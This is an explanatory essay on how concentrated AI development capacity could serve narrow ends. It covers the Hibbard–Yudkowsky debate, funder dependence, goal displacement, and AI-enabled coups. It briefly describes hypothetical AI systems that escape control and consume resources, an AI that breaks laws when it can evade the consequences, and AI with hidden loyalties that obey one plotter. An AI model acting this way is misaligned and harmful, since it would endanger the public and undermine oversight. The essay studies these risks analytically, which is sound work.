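# The dangers of concentrated AI development capacity

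## The argument and its first statement

AI development capacity is the capital, chips, electricity, data and staff that an organisation needs to train and run the strongest AI models. It is concentrated when a few organisations hold most of it. Writers on AI safety and governance worry about this chiefly because of general AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Whoever controlled such a system could put a very large amount of skilled work to any purpose, without hiring or persuading the people who do that work now. Who built it first and what they wanted from it would therefore matter to everybody.

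One argument about this danger does not need a villain. It has four steps:

1. Building general AI takes resources that only a few organisations hold or can raise.
2. Those organisations answer to ends other than the public's: a company to its investors, a military agency to its government.
3. The AI takes on its owners' ends, or its makers build it carelessly while they pursue those ends.
4. So the first general AI will probably serve narrow ends, unless something outside the developer intervenes.

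Step 1 depends on how much general AI costs to develop. If it turns out to be cheap, or if latecomers can copy the leaders for a small fraction of what the leaders spent, capacity will spread and the later steps of the argument will mostly not apply.

Step 2 is a claim about organisations, and a developer that kept its founding public purpose as it grew would be a counterexample. The histories of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are relevant to whether that happens. Other critics find step 2 too mild because they expect particular people to seize power on purpose, and they consider a slow change in a company's aims less serious.

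Step 3 assumes that a powerful AI will pursue the aims its owner chooses. People who think that nobody knows how to give such an AI any chosen aim reject this step, and for them it hardly matters who the owner is.

Several disputes concern step 4. Being first matters much only if one developer can get so far ahead that the others cannot catch up. The outside intervention might come from law, auditors or the developer's own staff, but it is unclear whether any of these is strong enough. People also disagree about how many developers there should be. Some prefer one or very few, because rivals in a race cut corners, while others prefer many, with open models that anyone can run and modify.

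### What training a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its day. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which use very long lists of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a stretch of text into an output such as a guess at the next word. Training sets these numbers. Software feeds the network a passage, compares its guess with the actual next word, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later stages, the network attempts tasks such as answering questions or writing programs, and the software reinforces whatever led to high-scoring answers. The developer decides what scores highly, which is one way an owner's aims can shape the model.

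Researchers measure the work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. For the first stage there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word-pieces in the training text)

Two of the six operations go into making the guess and four into working out the corrections. Under this rule, doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text quadruples the computation needed. The rule fits networks that use all their parameters on every word-piece, but some designs use only part of them.

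No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time. Developers therefore link great numbers of specialised chips, which train the same model at once and exchange their results after every round. This favours housing them close together, with very fast connections. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the site needs an industrial power supply and cooling to match. Somebody has to buy the buildings and chips, or sign a long lease on them, before the model earns anything. Further costs come from failed trial runs, the salaries of the people who know how to keep a large run stable, and running the finished model for its users.

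That is why step 1 looks plausible, but it need not always hold. Better methods reduce the computation that a given ability requires, so later models with that ability can cost much less than the first.

### What "friendly" meant

The argument is older than these models. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on visualising weather data and on machine intelligence, set it out in May 2003 in a dispute with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on "Friendly AI".

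Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had coined the term "friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond human ability. The term describes how an AI acts, so a friendly AI need not feel or imitate friendship. According to *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction, the test is whether the system's actions benefit humanity on the whole.

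An unfriendly AI fails that test, though it need not be hostile. Yudkowsky discussed the case of an AI that is given the task of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, exterminating humanity along the way. In the argument about concentrated capacity, the word also applies to developers who act on goals that conflict with the interests of people at large, with or without ill will.

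Yudkowsky did not want governments to enforce friendliness. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well, whereas a committee would impose whatever guidelines sounded plausible to it. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a friendly AI if people obeyed it. But he conceded that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but not a friendly one, which matters for step 1. If differences in funding came to count for more than differences in talent, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of friendliness.

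### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, criticised the trust in researchers. He argued that the first ideas might well come from individuals who wished to serve everyone, but that wealthy organisations would then get them by reading public papers, buying the ideas, or employing the people who had them. Governments might seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

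Hibbard then turned from ownership to values. He believed that intelligence rests on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it reward, so the choice of reward determines the system's purpose. The organisation that built the machine would make that choice, not the researchers it employed. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Two days later, Hibbard (2003) wrote in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, posted to the same mailing lists as the critique, that AIs built to maximise profit might empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and that AIs built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

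He thought the institute's own guidelines made this worse because they used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" and left the programmers or the AI to define them. An organisation with narrow interests could define the words to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines. This is a good point, and it does not depend on his theory of intelligence.

Hibbard returned to the matter in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), after the institute proposed a new theory under which an AI would work out what humanity would collectively want and act on that. He found it hard to imagine such a small group reaching general AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government, and he expected the US government to take over the project if the group succeeded. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor at the university's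 Milwaukee campus who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government threatened Davida with prison if he continued the work or publicised it. One case from cryptography does not establish what a government would do about AI, and Hibbard added that the government had since more or less given up trying to suppress such research.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, rejected the inference that a machine would share its owner's ends, because he thought the real danger was builders who did not understand what they were making. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, still held the opposite view a decade later. He expected researchers to solve the technical problems and called the greatest risks political.

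### Harm without intent

Later in the same exchange, Hibbard extended the argument beyond greedy companies and ambitious governments. On 26 May he wrote that even generally well-meaning institutions "may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives" (Hibbard, 2003). He did not explain how this would happen or give any examples.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, observed that the largest investments in AI at the time came from people with two "relatively innocent" motives. Some wanted an advantage in financial trading, and others wanted machines to replace soldiers so that fewer would die. He thought the danger would come when the same programmes produced machines much more intelligent than people that kept these aims.

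The 2014 book contains a fuller example, an invented company named Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. Its central AI learns from all those conversations a model of society too complex for any human to follow. The chief executive can no longer give it sensible detailed instructions, so he gives up and tells it to maximise profits. A person given that order would weigh it against ordinary rules such as not stealing and not killing. The AI, as Hibbard describes it, avoids such acts only where their legal consequences would reduce profits, and commits them where it can escape those consequences. Because the story is fictional, it is not evidence of how often real firms would behave this way, but it shows how steps 2 and 3 can both hold in a firm where nobody intends harm.

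In the message of 26 May, Hibbard gave his personal judgement that the probability of unsafe AI without regulation was "close to 1.0". The argument alone does not support a figure that high. If each of the first three steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Unsafe AI could also come about in other ways, which would raise the total, but those would need separate arguments.

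### Three routes to harm

Hibbard's examples mix several kinds of failure, which call for different safeguards.

Goal drift is a gradual shift in what an organisation actually pursues, away from its stated purpose. It can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a laboratory sets out to build AI for medicine, borrows heavily to buy chips, and starts selling advertising to pay its lenders. Some years later, most of its engineers work on holding users' attention, though nobody ever decided to give up medicine.

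A power grab is a deliberate attempt by a person or small group to take control they have no legitimate claim to. Hibbard warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Rulers have always needed these soldiers, who could refuse an order.

Loss of control means that the AI pursues something its developers did not intend. Hibbard borrowed an example associated with Yudkowsky, in which a machine's only goal is to play chess as well as possible. The machine dismantles infrastructure and human bodies to enlarge its circuits, which leaves its owner no better off than anyone else.

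A charter that binds directors to a public purpose might slow goal drift but do nothing about the chess machine. Perfect technical control would stop the chess machine but make a power grab easier. Omniscience suffers from two failures at once, because an ordinary commercial aim is passed to a system that nobody can supervise.

### The draft regulation

Hibbard thought a society could ban AI, leave it alone, or regulate it. He considered a ban technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits. Yudkowsky then challenged him to name one regulation that would improve the odds, in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard (2003) replied on 29 May with a draft, and admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

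The draft covers every learning machine that runs at N operations a second or faster. His guess for N was 10^15, which is 25 times the speed of a Japanese supercomputer centre. He had linked to a photograph of that centre as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. Harmless learning systems above the threshold could be exempted on application. Builders may give a covered machine only one initial reward, human happiness. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

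He offered two ways to enforce it. In the strict version, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the threshold. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would carry a mechanism that detected their use in large clusters and shut them down unless the operator held an inspection certificate. The looser version would also license outside projects, but inspectors would work inside their design teams and the designers would bear the burden of proof. Treaties would extend the system abroad through inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

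The enforcement plan relies on step 1. Hibbard noted that chips are everywhere but chip factories are few, and that a project of the necessary size consumes resources and employs people who talk. The scale that limits general AI to a few developers also makes those developers easy to find. He listed developments that would undermine the plan, including a technology that gave vast computing power to anyone with $100 million and a system that reached human-level intelligence on only 10^11 operations per second. Either would weaken both the plan and the argument that concentration is dangerous.

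The happiness rule was the weak part. Yudkowsky objected that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy it. Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that a truly intelligent system would learn what makes people happy over a lifetime and would not settle for the outward signs. This assumes the system would care about what the signs stand for, which was the point in dispute. A fixed speed threshold has a simpler defect. As chips improve, a threshold chosen to cover only giant machines will eventually cover ordinary ones.

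The strict version also contains a tension, because Hibbard had named governments among the owners with narrow ends and here gave one government a monopoly. He answered that the government must itself be under democratic control, backed by an aggressive public movement like those for consumer protection and the environment. This answer depends on the public taking an interest, and Hibbard accepted that where it does not, the lobbying of special interests usually decides policy. He later added a case for openness in *Open Source AI*.

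## How large resources can change a developer's goals without anyone intending it

Hibbard did not explain how well-meaning institutions would come to compromise safety, but economists, sociologists and AI researchers have described at least five mechanisms by which this could happen. None requires a dishonest founder, and one works even if everyone involved keeps the same values.

Concentration may come about without a plan. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was uneasy about how much power a few people in AI held, and that this had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, *Fortune*). He was talking about who ends up leading these companies, which he thought was partly random. His remark is therefore evidence about how power became concentrated, but not about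 what the leaders then do with it.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and the people who produce it earn little. A company with enough capital to collect and process information on a huge scale can still profit, and AI makes the processing much more efficient. They expect most of the value of recorded information to end up with a few holders of capital who do not answer to the public. Their forecast describes how capacity could become concentrated even if nobody sought power.

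### Selection

Suppose that 100 organisations set out to build general AI for the public good. Fifty are strict about that mission and refuse money whose conditions might compromise it. The other fifty are flexible and take the money. Every organisation has to pass five funding rounds, and any that fails a round closes. A strict organisation passes each round with probability 0.6 and a flexible one with probability 0.9. The expected numbers after five rounds are:

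strict: 50 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 3.9

flexible: 50 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 29.5

The strict share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, although no one, including the surviving founders, has changed their mind.

The high cost of training the strongest models makes this worse. If only three of the survivors, picked at random, can afford it, the chance that all three are flexible is about two in three. For three picked at random from the original hundred, it would have been about one in eight.

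The figures are invented, and the result depends on the gap between the two probabilities. Each round multiplies the ratio of strict to flexible organisations by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If strict organisations passed with probability 0.85, they would still make up about 43 per cent of the survivors after five rounds. Selection could also favour a public mission, if customers, donors or good engineers preferred strict organisations enough to give them better odds than flexible ones. The argument therefore needs evidence that investors penalise such a mission.

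In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground and eventually give way to firms that hand decisions to AI. They expect the same of states that rely on people for defence or administration when they compete with states that do not. This prediction assumes that competition is strong and that no common rule applies to everybody. A law that made every firm keep the same oversight would remove the advantage of dropping it.

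### Dependence on funders

Organisations that survive selection may still change what they do because they depend on others for resources. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations come to serve whoever controls the resources they cannot do without, a view known as resource dependence theory. Dependence is greatest when the resource is vital, when the supplier can freely decide who gets it and how they use it, and when there are few other suppliers. Managers then give the supplier's wishes more weight than those of groups that provide nothing the organisation needs, even if the supplier makes no threat.

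Computing power fits this description well. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Cloud companies rent out computers in large data centres. The results appeared a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study that also collected the publicly reported sums:

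| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them as payment for computing. The cloud companies also received equity or rights to profits, and a share of the developers' revenue. At least one could consult with its developer and receive advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud, or offer a substantially better model outside that cloud. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It also had an observer on OpenAI's board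 until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards.

A break would hurt the developer more than the cloud company. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its developer failed to pay, it could resell the computers or use them itself. A developer that leaves may have to rewrite software for different chips and move enormous amounts of data. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and seems to have still been moving 17 months later. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of both funds and computing for the developers the staff studied, which meets the condition that a developer have few alternatives.

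The companies' submissions run to September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025, so the study does not cover later changes to the deals. The terms give cloud companies influence they could use, but are not evidence that any company used it to weaken a developer's safety work or public mission. Staff noted that partners had exercised their rights to varying degrees, but staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In January 2025, Commissioner Ferguson accepted part of the study and dissented from part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined.

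A cloud company that builds its own products on a developer's model also depends on that developer, and would suffer if the developer left. Anthropic had two rival cloud companies as investors, and according to press reports that FTC staff cited, both held non-voting shares. By Pfeffer and Salancik's account, a developer in this position should have more freedom than one with a single exclusive supplier.

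### Goals that are easy to measure

An investor can measure a product's revenue, user numbers and scores on standard tests much more easily than whether it leaves the public better off. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why this difference matters when one party pays another to do several tasks. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores.

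In a simple version of the model, the teacher divides her effort between raising scores, e₁, and encouraging creativity, e₂. The school can measure only the scores, so it pays

pay = fixed salary + b × (rise in test scores)

where b is the rate of the bonus. The strain on the teacher depends on her total effort, e₁ + e₂, and not on how she splits it. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, but only an hour spent on scores earns more money. With any bonus above zero, a teacher who cares only about pay and strain will spend no time on creativity. If the school needs both, and an education without creativity is worth nothing to it, the best bonus is zero, even though scores are easy to measure.

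This result holds only if the teacher will do some work for a fixed salary and divide it sensibly between the two tasks when neither earns a bonus. The tasks must also compete for her effort. If working on scores made it easier to encourage creativity, a bonus for scores could increase both.

Holmström later won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. His prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he moved from models that dealt only with pay for performance to studying employees with many tasks and the non-financial ways firms guide them. MIT Sloan's account of the lecture includes his advice to use weaker incentives where some of the work is hard to observe. The education website tutor2u gives the example of teachers in Atlanta who went to prison for fixing exam results after the United States had tied rewards and penalties to tests.

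Managers at an AI company who must show investors growth to raise the next round of funding have a reason to move staff and chips towards whatever raises revenue or benchmark scores. Research into a danger that may appear in five years, or into whether a product should exist at all, has no comparable measure, so it can lose resources without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

Safety work and revenue do not always compete, though. Business customers will pay more for an AI system that follows instructions and does not leak their data, so investors have reason to fund that kind of safety. The model gives most cause for concern about harms to people who are not customers, and about harms that occur after the investors have sold their shares. A developer can try to solve this by inventing ways to measure safety, but these may cover only part of what matters, and managers would then neglect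 the rest in the same way.

### Means that become ends

Organisations can also lose sight of a purpose while working on something that was supposed to serve it, which sociologists call goal displacement. In *Political Parties*, Robert Michels (1911) studied European socialist parties, mainly the Social Democratic Party of Germany. A party that wanted democracy needed paid officials, newspapers and funds to win it. The officials gained skills and status that ordinary members lacked, and they became cautious about anything that might endanger the organisation they depended on. Michels concluded that a few people end up ruling every large organisation, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy.

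Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) described a similar change among officials, who come to treat a rule as an end although it began as a means. His example was Bernt Balchen, who had flown Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the law required five years of continuous residence and he had been away in Antarctica on an American expedition.

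The "iron law" is too strong. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) studied the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union in which two internal parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. Its members were unusually equal in pay and education, and many knew each other outside work. Lipset, Trow and Coleman did not think these conditions were common, but the case shows that growth does not always produce entrenched leaders and that an organised internal opposition can help prevent entrenchment.

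The reasoning most likely to displace an AI developer's original goals is "we must lead in order to be safe". It can begin sensibly, since a developer that wants AI to go well may need access to the strongest models to study them, and governments may listen to it only if it is at the frontier. But staying there takes money, so the developer needs customers, and customers want new products. A safety test that would delay a product by three months then looks harmful to safety, because a less careful rival might take the lead in the meantime. The developer can use the same reasoning at every later release.

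Giving up some caution to stay ahead could reduce the total danger if a careless rival would otherwise take over and the careful developer would use its lead well. But this argument can justify a large compromise as easily as a small one, and it sets no limit. A developer can set one by saying in advance which sacrifices it would refuse to make for the lead, and what it would do if keeping the lead required them. Without such a commitment, outsiders cannot tell whether a company wants the lead for the sake of safety or has come to value it for itself, and the company's own managers may not be able to tell either.

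### Less need for the public

The mechanisms so far act on a developer, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the society around it. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. The second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

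In the United States, payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and ordinary consumers would have less influence over what firms produce. Strikes would also lose their force. This could happen while output grew quickly and most people lived comfortably on public payments or on shares. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, whereas in absolute disempowerment people struggle to meet basic needs.

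The same reasoning applies to states. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. One that relies on human soldiers and police has to avoid orders that too many of them would refuse. If machines provided both the revenue and the force, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily, even if elections continued.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and need little from their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025) base the whole argument of *The Intelligence Curse* on that comparison. They fear that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in people, because people will no longer bring a return. They think AI could be worse than oil, since oil runs out and its owners still need workers to run the rest of the state. Company taxes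 supplied about 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be one sign of the change they expect.

Rentier states differ widely, however. Drago and Laine quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014 and had each lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway had a stable democracy and capable officials before it found oil, and it became one of the richest and best-governed countries. Rulers whose income does not depend on their citizens can evidently neglect them, but they don't have to. Eibl and Hertog attribute the Omani government's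 generosity to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that threat.

Someone at a frontier developer has now made a version of this argument. Dean Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, and in June 2026 he announced that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). On 20 August, Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) argued that political power has always rested on the labour and consent of many people, who served as soldiers and officials and paid taxes. Once machines can do all this, rulers may no longer have to bargain with the public. Ball considers the concentration of power the most serious category of long-run AI risk.

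Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, and he says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. He does not want power spread as widely as possible, because he also fears a world in which any malicious person could harm millions. The essay carries a notice that it gives his own views and not OpenAI's, so it is a statement of concern that does not bind the company. Ball himself takes from James Madison the warning that written guarantees alone do not stop people from seeking power.

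Jedlička (2026) objects to this whole family of forecasts in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas past societies have fought over new technologies. People also act on what they believe is coming. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and a widespread belief that AI is about to make workers powerless could set off conflict well before any AI could make them powerless.

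This objection weakens any claim that the process is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might notice and resist, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to turn governments and public opinion against such resistance. The disagreement is mostly about timing, because workers have strong means of resistance only if they organise before they are replaced. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but no reason to be sure that the public would win.

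### Hospitals and nursing homes

Nobody can test the last mechanism directly because general AI does not exist yet. It is easier to check whether pressure from owners and funders changes what an organisation does. American health care is a useful test case because hospitals and nursing homes often change owners, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, keeps detailed patient records.

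Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied nursing homes owned by private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually plan to sell them within a few years. Because healthier patients might choose different homes from sicker ones, the researchers based their comparison on how far patients lived from the homes. People tend to enter a home near where they live, and whether that home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are. The researchers estimated that private equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about 11 per cent. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance and may not hold for others.

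*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals that they had not. After the purchase, complications such as falls and infections rose by about 25 per cent relative to the comparison group, or 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Deaths in hospital decreased slightly, which may be because the patients were somewhat younger and the hospitals transferred more of them elsewhere. There was no difference in deaths by 30 days after discharge.

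A change from non-profit to for-profit status seems closer to what AI companies have gone through, and the evidence on that change is much less alarming. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, followed 237 hospitals that converted and 631 that did not. The converted hospitals improved their profit margins by 2.2 percentage points, against 0.4 for the others. The researchers found no difference in death rates or quality of care, and no fall in the share of poor or minority patients.

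*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) helps explain how this can happen. Duggan found that after California began paying hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients, private non-profit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones, and both drew the more profitable poor patients away from public hospitals. The public hospitals responded little because local governments took back the extra revenue.

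These studies suggest that legal form matters less than the pressure that comes with the money. Non-profit status did not stop managers from chasing revenue, and losing it did not visibly harm patients. Purchases by owners with heavy debts and short time horizons did harm patients. If the same holds for AI developers, the terms of an investment deserve at least as much attention as the charter. The comparison is limited because owners do not choose hospitals at random, and because hospitals answer to inspectors and insurers, who understand good care far better than anyone understands good conduct in AI development.

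### Experiments on power and behaviour

Many people believe that power changes people's characters. If it does, that would add to the mechanisms above, but none of them depends on it.

The most famous evidence for this effect, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is poor. Students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners, and Philip Zimbardo, who ran the experiment, blamed the situation. Thibault Le Texier examined the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and what result they hoped for.

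Smaller experiments have also been hard to replicate. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 people to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Among those who recalled having power, 33 per cent drew the E so that it would look backwards to someone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's position. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 3* with about 2,700 students at 20 sites and found no such effect.

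Experiments with real money and real authority are more convincing. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options behaved more selfishly. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Even so, an hour-long game is weak evidence about executives who have lawyers, colleagues and reputations to consider. The selfish choices may also reflect the temptation of a larger prize rather than a change in character.

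### Corporations as misaligned AI

Some critics think the structural view describes something that already exists. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's story about an AI that is meant to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave this way when they pursue growth and market share regardless of the consequences. He argued that both the companies and the AI lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense. He suggested that executives fear such an AI because they imagine it behaving like their own companies.

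Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He objected to treating a literal claim about computers as a metaphor for capitalism. He is correct that executives' reasons for worrying about AI have no bearing on whether they are right to worry. Chiang's theory of their motives also fits the history badly. Yudkowsky was working at a small non-profit in 2001 when he wrote about an AI that turns the solar system into computers.

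The comparison applies to organisations in that a company can pursue a target that none of its employees would defend as an end in itself, and replacing one manager may not change the target. But a company differs from the strawberry machine in ways that make it safer. People carry out its decisions, and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. It works at human speed, has property that a court can seize, and cannot think much better than its best employees.

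Several of these protections depend on the company's need for people. If AI replaced most of the staff, a company could carry out a harmful decision much faster and without asking anyone who might object. The analogy is therefore weak for today's corporations but more worrying for automated ones.

### What observers could check

To detect selection, a study would have to include the organisations that failed. It would need to list all the organisations that set out to build general AI, record how strict each was at the start, and see which obtained enough money to stay at the frontier. Interviews with the survivors would not reveal selection, because the survivors may be sincere.

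If dependence on funders shapes a developer's policies, those policies should change soon after it accepts new funding terms, in the direction the funder prefers. A developer with several competing funders should change less than one with a single funder. Changes that come at other times, or that displease the main investor, would count against this explanation.

If measurable goals crowd out goals that are harder to measure, we would expect safety research's share of staff and computing power to fall as a company's revenue grows. Work without an obvious customer or a standard benchmark should lose the most, while work that makes products more reliable should lose little. The effect should be larger at companies that tie bonuses to revenue than at those that pay fixed salaries.

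Goal displacement would show most clearly in how a developer treats its commitments. A developer whose goals had shifted would keep its stated purpose but repeatedly weaken the promises that threatened its lead. If its goals had not shifted, it would at least once give up money or delay an important release at a point it had named beforehand. A single delay might be for show, especially if the developer lost little by it, so the size of the sacrifice matters.

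The wider loss of public influence should show up first in national accounts, with wages falling as a share of output and governments drawing more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Spending on education and other investments in people would then fall in countries where voters have little power, and hold up better in countries with strong democratic institutions. If this spending held up everywhere, the comparison with oil states would look wrong.

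Some observations would help distinguish an unintended change in a developer's goals from a deliberate power grab. A leader who wants personal control will try to weaken the people who could remove or overrule him, even when this does nothing for revenue. If structural pressure is the cause, a new chief executive with the same investors, costs and rivals should soon make similar choices.

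## The view that deliberate seizure of power is the greater danger

Writers who worry about power grabs think it matters a great deal who runs a frontier developer, because advanced AI could let one person do what has so far taken the cooperation of thousands. They can accept that structural pressure gradually changes how companies behave. But in their view, a president or chief executive who used AI to take over a state could do far more damage and might be impossible to remove.

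In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in detail how people could use AI to seize power. Their paper, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the likeliest plotters, and they think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Although mature democracies have had almost no coups, they argue that AI could change this through AI workforces that obey one person, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

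### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Plotters depend on other people just as rulers do, and any accomplice might refuse or warn somebody. Suppose a plot needs n people, each of whom independently obeys and keeps quiet with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them do so is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77 per cent for 5 people but about 0.6 per cent for 100. If AI systems could do the work of 95 of those 100 people, the plot would be much more likely to succeed, even if the plotters were no more ruthless.

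Real soldiers do not decide independently, and many will side with whoever seems to be winning. Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Large armies therefore give less protection than the calculation suggests. Even so, those plotters had to persuade people, and a plotter with an obedient automated force would have to persuade fewer.

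Davidson and colleagues worry most about the armed forces. Drones and robots that fully replaced soldiers could take all their orders from one person. A head of state might push for military AI that put his commands above the law, and competition with other countries could lead an army to adopt such systems before anyone had built proper safeguards. A leader could also begin outside the army, using AI to watch opponents, censor the press and spread propaganda while he gradually removed the limits on his office. Once he was secure, he could use AI to replace even the supporters who had helped him.

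Company leaders face a similar restraint. Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that they have relied on boards and senior executives much as heads of state have relied on generals and intelligence chiefs. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the people and systems that run the company keep obeying that executive.

### Loyalties that tests could miss

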